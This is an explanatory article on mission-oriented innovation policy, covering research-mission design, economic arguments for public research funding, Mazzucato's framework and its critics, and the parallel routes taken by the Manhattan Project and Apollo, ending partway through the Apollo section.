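# Mission-oriented innovation policy and grand-challenge research funding

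## What a research mission is

A research mission is a publicly funded programme that a government or funding agency organises around a stated goal, usually with a deadline. Other public research funding supports a discipline, such as chemistry, or proposals on topics that scientists choose themselves. The best-known mission is the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. More recent missions aim to tackle cancer, clean up polluted oceans and cut cities' net greenhouse gas emissions to zero. Mission-oriented innovation policy is the wider practice of steering research, industry, public purchasing and regulation towards such goals.

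Supporters expect missions to concentrate effort on problems that scattered projects leave unsolved. Critics doubt that officials can pick the right problems. They also worry that missions could take money from exploratory science, which researchers begin without a practical result in mind.

### The parts of a mission

A grand challenge is a broad social problem, such as public health, ageing or climate change, from which a government can draw narrower missions. A health ministry that wants to tackle tuberculosis has chosen a narrower problem than public health, but naming a disease is not enough to define a mission.

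The ministry needs a goal, say a vaccine that protects adults. It needs an end state, the observable condition under which the mission counts as achieved, and this takes more words than the goal did: a vaccine that halves the rate of disease in a three-year trial, and that a medicines regulator has licensed. It needs a date, perhaps 2036. The portfolio is the set of projects that the ministry pays for under the one goal. Here it might hold four candidate vaccines that work on different principles, plus a search for a blood marker that shows protection sooner than waiting for people to fall ill. Finally, somebody must have the power to stop the third candidate and move its money to the first. That is the coordinating body. (All the figures are invented.)

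*Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which established the European Union's research programme Horizon Europe, defines a mission as a portfolio of activities across disciplines and sectors. The portfolio must aim to achieve, within a set time, a measurable goal that individual projects could not reach. A mission should also affect society and policy-making, and matter to a significant part of the European population. A secret weapons programme would have difficulty meeting the last condition, and a mission for a very rare disease might too.

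The legal definition does not specify a coordinating body, and practice varies. The OECD brief *Mission-Oriented Innovation* (2021) places Japan's Moonshot programme among those led by the centre of government or a high-level committee, and Ireland's innovation prize among those run by a single agency. In Sweden, public authorities let firms and researchers write the agenda.

### Grants, calls, contracts and prizes

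The ministry could spend the same money on tuberculosis without any mission. A microbiologist may want to know how the bacterium lies dormant in the body for years. She writes a proposal, other scientists judge it, and the ministry pays if they rate it highly enough. This is investigator-initiated research. She chooses the question, and nobody has promised a vaccine. The European Research Council funds research this way, and European Union law describes its grants as "principal investigator-led".

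Targeted funding is money that a funder sets aside for a topic or goal it has chosen. For example, the ministry reserves a sum for tuberculosis and invites proposals, so the dormancy study competes only with other work on the disease. A call like this can run for twenty years without anyone being able to say it has finished, because it has a topic but no end state.

With a contract, the ministry specifies the work and buys it: run this trial, of this vaccine, in this many adults. Contracts can leave more room than that. European law provides for pre-commercial procurement, in which several suppliers develop competing solutions in phases and share risks and benefits with the buyer, who keeps any later bulk purchase separate. An inducement prize goes further still. The ministry announces the target beforehand and pays whoever hits it, so it has an end state but has given up control of the portfolio,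 and the losers bear the cost of their own failures. (A recognition prize, such as a medal for past work on tuberculosis, sets no target at all.)

A mission can use all of these instruments, but someone must have assembled them around a single goal and be able to rearrange them. The OECD's *Mission-oriented innovation*, a chapter on public-sector practice, makes the same distinction. It does not count a lone challenge prize or a general programme of applied research as a mission, though either may contribute to one. The distinction is loose in practice. No authority decides what can be called a mission, and the OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* includes a warning about "mission-washing", where officials attach the word to ordinary projects to benefit from its popularity.

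### Why governments pay for research at all

The standard economic argument for public research funding is that private firms, each acting sensibly, will together do too little research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced this market failure to three features of knowledge as a product.

One is uncertainty. A company cannot tell from its budget whether its tuberculosis vaccine will work. It also cannot easily insure against failure, because a payout for every failed vaccine would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large firm can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this was an imperfect remedy.

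Knowledge is also hard to own. If the company finds out which immune cells control the infection, its rivals can learn much of this from the product or by hiring its staff. Selling the finding outright is also difficult, because a buyer cannot judge what it is worth until he has seen it, and after that he has no need to pay for it.

Arrow's remaining reason is indivisibility. The finding costs the same to produce whether one laboratory uses it or a thousand do, and almost nothing to share. Society therefore gains most if everyone can use it for free, but a company that gives its findings away has no revenue to pay for them. Arrow concluded that a "downward bias" in spending on invention was very likely.

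Garber and Romer applied this reasoning to medicine in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*. They named two basic tools for a government, direct research subsidies and stronger property rights such as patents. By Arrow's logic, patents have a built-in drawback, because the better a patent works, the fewer people use the knowledge behind it.

These arguments support spending on research much more strongly than they support missions. The study of dormant bacteria suffers from the same market failure as the vaccine, probably more severely, since no firm could say which product would come of it. Richard Nelson, an economist who had made a similar argument in 1959, still held decades later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, that nobody can predict the range of inventions that basic research will make possible, but that it is often large.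 Justifying a mission requires a further premise, that the funder can choose a direction well. The economist Mariana Mazzucato supplies one with her idea of market shaping, which holds that the state should help to create markets and set their direction as well as correct their failures.

### Missions and diffusion

In *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987), the economist Henry Ergas compared technology policy in seven industrial countries and classified them by the purpose of their policies. The United States, Britain and France were mission-oriented, meaning they sought radical innovations that served clearly stated national goals. Those goals were largely military. In 1981 defence accounted for 54% of government research and development spending in the United States, 49% in Britain and 39% in France. Germany, Switzerland and Sweden, where the share ranged from 9% to 15%, were diffusion-oriented.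 Their governments set few technical objectives and focused on apprenticeships, industrial standards and cooperative research, so that many firms could each absorb new technology a little faster. Japan combined mission-oriented and diffusion-oriented policies.

Against tuberculosis, a mission-oriented ministry would pursue a new vaccine, while a diffusion-oriented one would train laboratory technicians, standardise the diagnostic test and get every clinic to use the existing drugs properly.

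Ergas saw concentration as the defining feature of mission-oriented research. A few officials choose a few technologies, and a few large firms do the work. He judged the results by whether programmes met their product goals, kept to their original time and cost, and reached their commercial aims. No country did very well, and Britain did worst. Its committees had little to gain from success, and its contracts seldom penalised failure. French agencies were abler but could rarely afford to try a second design. Those that succeeded tended to invent new missions in fields they did not understand, which Ergas called the "Frankenstein" effect. American programmes had the money to test several designs early, but their direct civilian benefits were modest. Ergas cites an estimate that only 12% of defence research funding in 1974 produced technology that went directly into clearly non-military uses.

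Ergas's comparison cannot settle whether missions are a good idea. The three mission-oriented countries had broadly similar policies but quite different results, and Ergas attributed most of the difference to conditions in each country, such as how easily American engineers changed jobs and how readily new firms could enter a market. In 1987, "mission" was also still associated with aerospace and nuclear reactors. Ergas classed American medical research as diffusion-oriented, so he might well have classed a tuberculosis programme the same way.

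### The Moon and the city

The word "mission" now also covers goals that no laboratory can reach by itself. A Moon landing has a clear technical end state, and the agency in charge can commission whatever hardware it lacks. Making a city climate-neutral also depends on the habits and spending of people outside the programme, such as those who own boilers and drive cars, and on rules that a research ministry does not write.

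A tuberculosis mission can have a technical goal or one that also requires social change. An excellent laboratory could deliver a licensed vaccine, but it could not by itself stop transmission in a city by 2040. That would also require less crowded housing and prisons, and patients who keep taking their drugs for months after they feel well. A government plan could list both goals under the same heading.

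Several economists of innovation thought the old models were misleading for the problems politicians now had in mind. Foray (2012), introducing a special issue of the journal *Research Policy* with David Mowery and Richard Nelson, wrote that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo were not the right models for new programmes of this sort. In a study for the next European research programme, the Joint Institute for Innovation Policy and its partners separated "accelerator" missions, which speed up research and innovation, from "transforming" ones, which try to change a whole system. The stakeholders they consulted preferred a mixture of the two, though that doesn't establish whether the mixture works.

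Evidence on the transforming kind is limited so far. Mission policies for cutting emissions "remain unproven", according to the OECD's *Reaching Net zero* (2023), and early signs were that they were too small and did not reach far enough beyond research policy. Accounting structures and legal rules, which research ministries cannot change alone, held them back. The OECD has since reported that most net-zero missions improve on earlier policies but still fall short of what national targets require.

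### Europe's return to missions

Europe returned to missions through grand challenges. On 7 and 8 July 2009, during Sweden's presidency of the EU, 350 researchers, funders, business people and politicians met in Lund, according to *European research must focus on the Grand Challenges* (2009) from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. They agreed on the *Lund Declaration* (2009), which asked Europe to move away from "current thematic approaches" and set research priorities by problem: global warming; supplies of energy, water and food; ageing; public health; pandemics; and security.

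The Lund Declaration contains no missions in the sense used here. It sets no end states or dates, and the responses it calls for are "broad areas of issue-oriented research". Its signatories also wanted more frontier research initiated by scientists, arguing that Europe would need varied knowledge for challenges nobody had foreseen. They were asking for both more steering and more exploration, so the tension between the two was there from the start.

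The declaration strongly influenced Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that preceded Horizon Europe, according to *The Lund Declaration 2015* (2015), the Swedish Research Council's summary of the follow-up text. For Horizon Europe, the Commission went further and proposed a limited number of missions with clear objectives, an idea that EU Monitor traces to a report by Mazzucato. All five missions started in late September 2021, according to the UK Research Office (UKRO, 2025).

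By then missions were common well beyond Brussels. The often-cited figure of 137 initiatives in 32 countries comes from *Mission-oriented research and innovation* (Fisher, Chicot and colleagues, 2018), an inventory that the European Commission published in May 2018. The OECD, which repeats the figure, notes that it includes private foundations. The inventory's abstract refers to an analysis of just over forty initiatives, seven of them in depth, so the larger number is best read as a long list. A newer OECD count, with data from 2 September 2025, has 241 active missions under more than 40 policies, down from 261 in 2024 as some early ones ended. The change from 137 to 241 doesn't show a trend, because the older figure counts initiatives and the newer one counts the separate missions inside them.

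The terminology is changing again. Commission papers on the next research programme refer to "directional initiatives" or "moonshots", while the existing missions continue. According to the ERA Portal Austria's *Missions* page, the soil mission's board appoints a new chair in September 2026.

### Five questions for every case

The Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project and the EU's mission for 100 climate-neutral cities have little in common, but they can be compared on five points: who chose the problem, what would count as finishing, what date the funder promised, how many approaches it funded, and what other spending the money displaced.

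A minister might choose the mission's problem after a patients' campaign, or the choice might be made by a panel of microbiologists or by companies that hope to sell a vaccine. Ergas thought the danger of capture by interest groups was greatest where a few officials dealt with a few large firms.

A mission's definition of completion matters as much for deciding when to stop as for judging success. A ministry can close a programme once a vaccine is licensed, but a goal such as "progress against tuberculosis" gives it no point at which to stop. The agencies behind Ergas's Frankenstein effect had reached their goals and carried on anyway. A promised date lets outsiders measure delay, though it helps to know whether scientists derived it from the length of a trial or it was chosen to suit an election.

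The number of routes a funder supports reflects how far it admits that it doesn't know which will work. If nobody can say which of four vaccine designs will work, paying for only one is a gamble. Paying for all four until results show which ones work costs more but is less risky. The OECD lists this among the expected benefits of missions, but cautions that it depends on how a mission is designed.

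Displacement is the hardest of the five to answer because projects that nobody funded leave no results to count. The vaccine money may have come out of the budget for the dormancy study, and immunologists who join the vaccine programme leave other work behind. Economists call this crowding out. Ergas believed that the United States suffered little from crowding out because the country had so many scientists and engineers, 6.2 for every thousand people in the labour force in 1981 against 3.9 in Britain. He suspected, but could not confirm, that missions in Britain had pushed out a substantial share of commercial research.

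## Mazzucato's mission framework and its critics

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has done more than any other scholar to popularise missions among policymakers, as her critics Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula acknowledge in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2023). *The Entrepreneurial State* (2011), a pamphlet she later expanded into a book, argued that governments can guide innovation and that American agencies had long done so. In articles published in 2016 and 2018, she developed a theory of policy from that history. Her report to the European Commission, *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018), set out how to choose missions and led to those in Horizon Europe. *Mission Economy* (2021) extended the argument to capitalism in general.

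### Fixing markets and shaping them

Arrow's argument justifies government funding of research but doesn't help decide which research to fund. In *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018), Mazzucato lists the usual remedies for market failure: public money for basic science, taxes on pollution, and incubators or loan guarantees where investors know too little about a young firm. In each case, officials take the market as it is and correct one defect. Mazzucato objects that innovation has a direction as well as a rate. In *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy* (2017), she called the orthodox approach "directionless".

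A carbon tax steers engineers away from coal without the government picking a technology. But it sets no deadline, and it may not be enough when a battery maker, a grid operator and a city council are each waiting for the others to move first. Diane Coyle, an economist who contributed to the mostly hostile book that Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula edited, thought such coordination problems were the strongest reason for having missions, but added that not every policy should be "shoehorned into a mission".

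Mazzucato's alternative is market shaping, in which the government first picks a direction, such as cheap low-carbon power. It then pays for work from the laboratory to the customer, including late stages that venture capitalists avoid because they usually want their money back within three to five years. It also changes taxes, regulations and its own purchasing so that firms earn more by moving in the same direction, which she calls tilting the playing field. If this works, firms come to expect growth there and invest money they would otherwise have kept or spent elsewhere, which economists call crowding in. In *From market fixing to market-creating* (2016), she argued that the agencies behind past missions had led the creation of new technologies and markets, as well as reducing risk for private investors. In Nesta's *Response to Geoff Mulgan's blog on "Public intellectuals"*, she traces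 the idea to Karl Polanyi, to Keynes, and to Nelson and Mowery's work on missions.

David Willetts, Britain's science minister from 2010 to 2014, had to present his investments in graphene and in a network of technology centres as remedies for market failure, because Treasury rules concentrated on it. In his review of *Mission Economy*, Willetts compares this to the tweaks that Ptolemaic astronomers made to save their theory. His account is good evidence that the rules fitted badly with what ministers wanted to do, though it doesn't show whether the investments were wise.

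### From the ocean to a project

Mazzucato's procedure starts with a grand challenge, such as the United Nations goal of conserving the oceans. The government turns this into a mission with a target and a date. It identifies the sectors that would have to contribute, then funds a portfolio of projects within and between them. The order matters because a government that begins with a sector, such as steel or shipbuilding, tends to end up with a list of industries to subsidise.

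Mazzucato gave five criteria for choosing a mission, and a follow-up report, *Governing Missions*, repeats them. The European Commission's announcement, *Bold science to meet big challenges* (2018), named three of her examples: a plastic-free ocean, 100 carbon-neutral cities by 2030, and a reduced burden of dementia. The table applies the criteria to the ocean mission, using details from her 2018 article.

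| Criterion | What it requires | A plastic-free ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, inspirational, with wide societal relevance | A goal that touches or inspires a significant part of the population | Europeans generate 25 million tonnes of plastic waste a year and recycle less than 30% of it |
| A clear direction | A yes-or-no or numerical target, and a time limit | Cut the plastic entering the sea by 90% and collect more than half of what is there, in about 5 to 10 years |
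| Ambitious but realistic research and innovation | Work that nobody would otherwise attempt, but that is feasible at least in theory | Chemistry of plastics, new packaging, collection stations at sea |
| Work across disciplines, sectors and types of organisation | A problem that no single industry or science can solve | Chemical engineers, marine biologists, fishermen and designers; the chemical, consumer goods and waste industries |
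| Multiple, bottom-up solutions | More than one possible route, with room for some to fail | Floating stations, nets that digest plastic, new materials, less plastic use |

Mazzucato translates the target of a 90% cut in plastic entering the sea into at least 7.2 million tonnes kept out, which implies that 8 million tonnes were entering. That was roughly the usual estimate at the time for the whole world in a year, and European laboratories and laws have little control over most of it. She also wants ships and stations to collect at least 2 million tonnes a year. Over ten years that makes 20 million tonnes, which is more than half the plastic in the sea only if the sea holds less than 40 million. Determining whether the mission was complete would require deciding whose plastic counts and agreeing on how much was in the sea at the start.

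A clean ocean, like a climate-neutral city, depends on laws and habits as well as technology. A better net for collecting plastic is of limited use if people keep throwing away as much as before. Mazzucato cites Nelson on why the technology that reached the Moon could not end poverty.

### ROAR

Mazzucato uses the acronym ROAR for the issues a government must work out to run a mission it has chosen. The letters stand for routes, organisations, assessment, and risks and rewards.

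Routes are the directions of change, and the government has to decide who helps choose them. Mazzucato wants political direction from above, combined with public debate. Organisations are the agencies that run the mission. They need staff who understand the technology and are allowed to take risks. She recommends learning from DARPA, the American defence research agency, and Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, among others. In her account, both have brought in outside experts, whereas many governments have outsourced their own expertise to consultants.

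Assessment is more contentious. Economists usually estimate a programme's costs and benefits before it starts, then check the estimates afterwards. Mazzucato prefers continuous monitoring because she believes static cost-benefit analysis would stop most bold missions at the outset. An early estimate will leave out any effects of a mission that nobody foresaw. The difficulty with this argument is that early estimates for every rival use of the money will also leave out unforeseen effects.

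Mazzucato illustrates her argument about risks and rewards with two loans that the US Department of Energy guaranteed: $500 million for the solar company Solyndra, which failed, and $465 million for the carmaker Tesla. Venture capitalists expect several failures for each success, she writes, but they also own part of the successes. A government could share in its successes through shares, royalties or a cap on the price it pays for the resulting products. This would make failures easier for taxpayers to bear, but it wouldn't improve the government's choice of investments.

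ROAR is a list of questions, and Mazzucato calls it a starting point. Two ministries could both follow it and run their missions quite differently, so the framework is hard to test as a whole.

Mazzucato's critics test parts of her framework, and she has given them little direct reply. In April 2022 she dismissed an earlier book from the same circle as an attack on a "strawman" and promised a longer response. Henrekson and colleagues say it had not come when they asked four months later. The replies below therefore come mostly from her own published work and from people who share her aims.

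### What a government can know

Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula argue that policymakers lack the information to design missions because it is scattered among engineers, investors and customers, and no ministry can collect it all. Christopher Boudreaux, an economist at Florida Atlantic University, argues in *Mission Impossible* that a company whose product costs more than people will pay loses money and eventually has to stop, but a ministry gets no such signal.

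In Mazzucato's framework, the government picks the problem and leaves the solution open. She calls this "picking the willing". Money goes to organisations in any sector that want to work on the problem, several approaches run side by side, and some fail. Officials need to know less under this approach, but they still have to choose a problem that research can help with, set a target that is neither trivial nor hopeless, and decide which of the willing organisations to fund. Mazzucato accepts that these choices will produce some winners and many losers.

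Boudreaux's own alternative has a larger gap. He expects markets to turn green unaided, because fossil fuels will become scarcer and more expensive while clean energy gets cheaper and consumers demand it. But the price of coal leaves out the damage from burning it, which could become severe long before coal runs short. He also points to 4Ocean, a company that funds ocean clean-ups through merchandise sales and donations. He doesn't say how much plastic it removes, so he gives no way to compare it with the 2 million tonnes a year in Mazzucato's mission.

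The history of solar power, as a supporter of Mazzucato tells it in Boston Review, is difficult for both Mazzucato and her critics. The United States paid for research and bought early panels. Japan coordinated its electronics companies, which put solar cells into watches and calculators, and then subsidised panels on homes. Germany combined Japanese subsidies with American fixed-price contracts on a much larger scale. Chinese entrepreneurs, most of them trained in Australia, met the German demand, and large state loans followed only after they had proved themselves. Governments paid for much of this, so the market alone did not set the direction. Yet no government planned the sequence, and each leading country lost its lead within a few years.

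The Boston Review contributor concludes that governments should experiment with policies as well as technologies by trying each in one place, evaluating it, and copying what works. On this view, a mission needs less foresight but much more willingness to admit mistakes. The contributor also warns that keeping the knowledge at home would slow progress, which is uncomfortable for politicians who promote missions as a way to beat other countries.

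Whether governments know enough is largely an empirical question. The best evidence would come from comparing similar problems that some governments tackled through missions and others through tax credits, prices or ordinary grants, including the full cost of each approach. Solar power is only one case, and governments supported it with nearly all of these approaches.

### Popular problems and important ones

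Randall Holcombe, another contributor to the critics' book, argues that even a well-informed government might choose missions badly, because the choice is always political and popularity will decide which problems are chosen. Once a mission is funded, the companies and agencies that depend on the money will defend it. He cites the American corn lobby, which influenced the law on how much ethanol goes into petrol.

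Mazzucato claims in Social Europe that focusing on problems makes industrial policy less open to capture by particular sectors. There is some sense in this, because a steel subsidy has an obvious lobby behind it, while a target for cutting carbon emissions is not tied to any one industry. Willetts admires much of her work but is less sure. In his experience, some attempts to set missions were amateurish, and people who lobby for a mission can be as self-serving as those who lobby for an industry.

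The critics' most dramatic case is Brazilian shipbuilding. After the discovery of deep-water oil, unions pressed President Lula's government to buy rigs at home instead of abroad, and the government added cheap loans and local-content rules. Employment in the industry rose from 1,900 in 2000 to 82,500 in 2014, then fell to 46,000 by 2016 amid corruption scandals. The case is weaker evidence against Mazzucato than it appears, because Brazil chose an industry and protected it, which she advises governments not to do.

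Germany's energy transition, the *Energiewende*, is a fairer test, because Mazzucato recommends it as a model. In her report, she notes that 90% of Germans supported its ambitions and praises its clear targets, including an end to nuclear power by 2022. Willetts thinks that popular anxiety after the Fukushima disaster pushed Germany into "the appalling mistake of replacing nuclear power with brown coal". If he is right, Mazzucato's criteria would not have prevented this mistake, because the nuclear exit had a date, a yes-or-no target and wide public support. She writes that relevance "does not necessarily equate with popularity", but she offers no way to tell the two apart and also wants missions to inspire the public.

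People value different things, so no amount of data can settle which problems matter most, but researchers can check whether popularity distorts the choice. For health missions, they could compare the diseases governments pick with the deaths and years of illness each one causes, and with what specialists thought before the announcement about the chances of progress.

### The famous successes

Mazzucato's case relies heavily on famous technologies. In the 2018 report she writes that most of the technology in smart products, from the internet to GPS, came out of past missions. But she later explains that the internet came from scientists in the late 1960s solving the problem of how to get several computers to communicate on one network, rather than from an objective set in advance. Coyle sees the same weakness in the wider argument, in which Mazzucato attributes intention to past successes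 and then concludes that what worked for the internet can work for other social aims.

Mazzucato calls the integrated circuit an unexpected spinoff of Apollo, but Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959, before Kennedy announced the Moon landing as a goal in 1961. The space programme may still have helped as a customer. Henrekson and colleagues accept that the state has mattered as a funder of research and a demanding buyer, which is a more modest role than choosing the direction of innovation in advance.

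For the critics' book, Maral Batbaatar and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and reports and found 49 missions, a wider sample than the famous cases, which alone would make almost any policy seem good. Of the 49, 59% were still running, 33% were successes according to the people who had started them, and 8% counted as failures. About four in five of the missions with a verdict had therefore gone well, by their originators' account. None of the 49 had a cost-benefit evaluation or an estimate of what else the money could have achieved, and only 51% had a deadline. Some goals were too vague for anyone to show whether they had been met, such as "establish a vital and innovative biotechnology landscape".

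The critics' choice of cases is selective too. They present their three detailed case studies as failures, but one of these is foreign aid, which is hardly a mission in Mazzucato's sense. The closest fit is the American plan to end homelessness, which had specific goals, dates and a coordinating agency. Between 2010 and 2022 its federal budget doubled, while the number of homeless people stayed about the same. By 2022 the government was spending $7.9 billion a year, or $13,500 per homeless person. The plan clearly failed to meet its stated goals, but this doesn't show that the money achieved nothing, because more people might have been homeless without it.

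Mazzucato agrees that many projects fail, and compares public agencies to venture capitalists, who depend on a few large gains. The comparison supports her argument only if someone adds up the gains and losses. To do this, researchers would need a complete list of missions, with each target and date recorded at launch, and would have to follow every mission to its end. The OECD's count of 241 active missions could be the beginning of such a list.

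### Concorde

Holcombe distinguishes engineering, which solves a problem, from entrepreneurship, which produces something worth more than it costs. He thinks governments can do engineering but have no good way to do entrepreneurship. Boudreaux similarly distinguishes invention from commercially viable innovation, and his main example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments paid for.

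Concorde remained in service until 2003, but neither government made a profit on it. Boudreaux puts the cost at more than $2 billion over 14 years. His source for that figure is a newspaper article from 1971, five years before the date he gives for completion, so it cannot be the final cost. He contrasts Concorde with Boeing's supersonic airliner. In his account, Boeing, as a private company, saw that production costs, fuel use and noise rules made the aircraft uneconomic, and cancelled it in 1971 after five years.

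This comparison omits that Boeing's aircraft was also a government programme. Washington ran the design competition and paid most of the development cost, and Boeing gave up after Congress voted in 1971 to end the funding. Concorde is still a good example of two governments persisting with an aircraft that was never going to pay. But it can't show that a company responsible for its own profits and losses would have done better, because Congress stopped the American spending.

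Mazzucato would probably class Concorde with the missions of the past. Her 2018 article reproduces a comparison in which the old defence, nuclear and aerospace programmes aimed at technical achievements with little regard for economic feasibility, while newer missions are meant to produce solutions that society can afford and spread widely. Judging whether a solution is affordable, however, requires weighing its costs against its benefits, and she distrusts the standard way of doing that.

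How much the objection matters depends on what a mission is meant to produce. Profit is a fair test for an airliner that sells tickets, but not for a tuberculosis vaccine whose users are mostly too poor to pay for it. For the vaccine, the funder could estimate how much illness it prevents per euro and compare that with other ways of spending the money. Both tests need fairly ordinary evidence. Boudreaux admits that his article has no empirical evidence on whether missions work in general, and he worries about cherry-picked cases on his own side too.

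### Growth and general capability

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, thinks missions distract governments from making their economies more productive. In *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?* he asks whether a strategy for AI and robotics or one for cleaner oceans would do more for Europe's competitiveness. He wants policymakers to ask whether the problem a proposed mission addresses deserves the money given the country's other needs, whether innovation policy is a better tool for it than regulation or direct public investment, and whether the promised economic gains will appear. He would keep missions that also build strong industries, such as one to make housing cheaper through 3D printing and robotic assembly.

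Mazzucato's report doesn't support Atkinson's claim that she belongs to a movement that wants to turn away from growth. She promises "innovation-led growth" in the subtitle and returns to investment and competitiveness throughout. His criticism that she doesn't admit a trade-off is stronger. She writes that action on health and the environment "must not be seen as a trade-off" with economic growth. Sometimes the two will go together, as they did in solar power. But a floating plastic collector and a factory robot may well need the same engineers, and a ministry would then have to choose between the projects.

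Willetts makes a friendlier version of the complaint, arguing that a country can set a sensible mission only if it already has strong basic science and general-purpose technology. The United States was developing the Saturn V rockets before Kennedy decided to send anyone to the Moon, and Willetts notes that *Mission Economy* gives this point one sentence. Mazzucato would reply that missions come on top of basic research, which bodies such as the European Research Council will continue to fund. That is reassuring only if funding for basic research is maintained once the missions start.

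To judge Atkinson's claim about growth, economists would have to compare productivity, exports and new firms in industries close to a mission with those in similar industries elsewhere. He offers no such figures, and he says the evidence for the economic benefits supporters promise is often thin or missing. The comparison would not settle whether a richer country should care more about its oceans or its car industry, and voters may reasonably disagree with him about that.

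### Stopping a mission

Several of these objections would matter less if governments closed failing missions quickly, but critics doubt that they will. In the critics' book, Jan Schnellenbach argues that overconfident politicians keep funding a project because they have already spent so much on it. Kathryn Waldron and Christopher Coyne add that public agencies have to use up each year's budget to justify the next one, so their managers gain little by cutting anything.

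Mazzucato's report does include ways to stop failing projects and missions. She wants intermediate milestones, with public data on progress. Funding should follow what she calls a "stage-gate" principle, under which a project receives its next instalment only after reaching a milestone. Managers should be able to move money away from projects that contribute nothing, and the government should be able to end the whole mission if the indicators consistently show that its goal is out of reach.

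But the report gives a minister who is reluctant to close a failing mission several ways to justify continuing it. The mission's budget may rise if extra money could make the difference. Officials may redefine the goal if the milestones suggest they framed it badly. A mission that misses its goal altogether may still count as a partial success because of useful spillovers. Each of these options is reasonable in some circumstances, but together they make it easy to carry on, and Mazzucato sets no number of missed milestones after which a mission must close.

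Much then depends on whether agencies report bad news. Rickard Björnemalm and colleagues read ten years of annual reports from three Swedish agencies and found 654 references to evaluations of the agencies' work. They classed 84% as positive and 4% as negative or critical. Vinnova, one of the agencies that Mazzucato holds up as a model, had the highest positive share, 92%. These figures suggest that a minister who relied on the annual reports would seldom learn that something had gone wrong. They don't prove that the evaluations themselves were lenient, because agencies write annual reports partly to promote themselves.

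Researchers could fairly easily test the objection that governments rarely stop failing missions. They could identify missions that missed milestones published at the start and count how many lost funding within the next two years. If most got a new name or a later deadline instead, the critics would have a strong case.

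## The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Both delivered what their sponsors asked for, so people who want a new mission usually invoke one or the other. Mazzucato's *Mission Economy* uses Apollo as its main example, American presidents have cited Apollo when announcing cancer programmes, and some people now want a Manhattan Project for AI.

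### Starting points

Neither project started from scratch. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, rather than the tonnes of uranium estimated earlier. President Roosevelt gave the bomb tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That same month, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. The basic physics was fairly well established by then, but nobody knew how to make the explosive material in quantity.

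When President Kennedy called in May 1961 for a Moon landing by the end of the decade, only one American had been to space, on a fifteen-minute flight. But the country had ballistic missiles and a large aircraft industry, and engineers were already developing the engine that would lift the Saturn V. *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley's (2023) economic study of the space race, describes the task as mostly combining existing technologies and speeding up their development.

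The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, argues that successful moonshots have a clear goal and a clear method for reaching it. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had a clear goal, but the method was open in each case, and their managers settled it in very different ways.

### Several routes to a bomb

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions and weighs about 1% more. In 1942 physicists had three serious ideas for exploiting that small difference in weight:

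- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through barriers full of tiny holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, and the plant repeats the step thousands of times.
- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply.
- A centrifuge spins the gas, and the heavier molecules drift outwards.

Another option was to make plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb, from uranium-238 in a nuclear reactor. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so chemists can extract the plutonium without having to separate isotopes. The reactor could use either graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons, which brought the total number of routes to five.

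In May 1942 a committee of scientists reviewed five methods of producing fissile material and could not say which was best. It recommended pursuing all five, because Germany might be ahead and a wrong choice could cause a delay the country could not make up. By the end of the year the managers had dropped the centrifuge and kept heavy-water reactors only as a backup. The Army then built full-size plants for both gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and graphite reactors at Hanford, Washington. It started building the gaseous diffusion plant before anyone had made a barrier that worked properly. In 1944, with uranium production behind schedule, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, added a plant for another method, thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing.

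Engineers ended up combining the three uranium methods rather than choosing one. They ran the plants in series, with thermal diffusion enriching the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion taking it further and the electromagnetic plant doing the final stage. That uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb, and plutonium from Hanford went into the Nagasaki bomb.

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, narrowed its options too. It had planned to set off the plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel. In 1944 its physicists found that reactor-made plutonium would start reacting too early for the gun design, and the bomb would fizzle. A small group had been working since 1943 on implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and the laboratory reorganised around this method. The group had cost very little, but parallel factories were expensive.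 By the end of 1945, Oak Ridge and Hanford had accounted for more than four-fifths of the project's spending, and Los Alamos for about 4%.

### Three ways to the Moon

NASA considered three main plans for landing astronauts on the Moon. In direct ascent, an enormous rocket would send one spacecraft to the lunar surface and back. In Earth orbit rendezvous, smaller rockets would launch the spacecraft's parts or its fuel separately, to be combined in Earth orbit before the crew left for the Moon. In lunar orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down to the surface and brought them back.

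The third plan saved a great deal of weight. By the rocket equation, the ratio of a craft's starting mass to its final mass is *e* raised to the power of its total change in speed divided by its exhaust speed. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a change of about 4 kilometres per second, and the exhaust of Apollo's engines left at about 3, so the ratio is roughly 3.8. Every tonne that made the round trip needed nearly three tonnes of fuel, before counting tanks and engines. The capsule that would carry the crew home weighed more than five tonnes and was not needed on the surface. With the capsule and the fuel for the trip home left in lunar orbit, a single Saturn V could launch the whole expedition.

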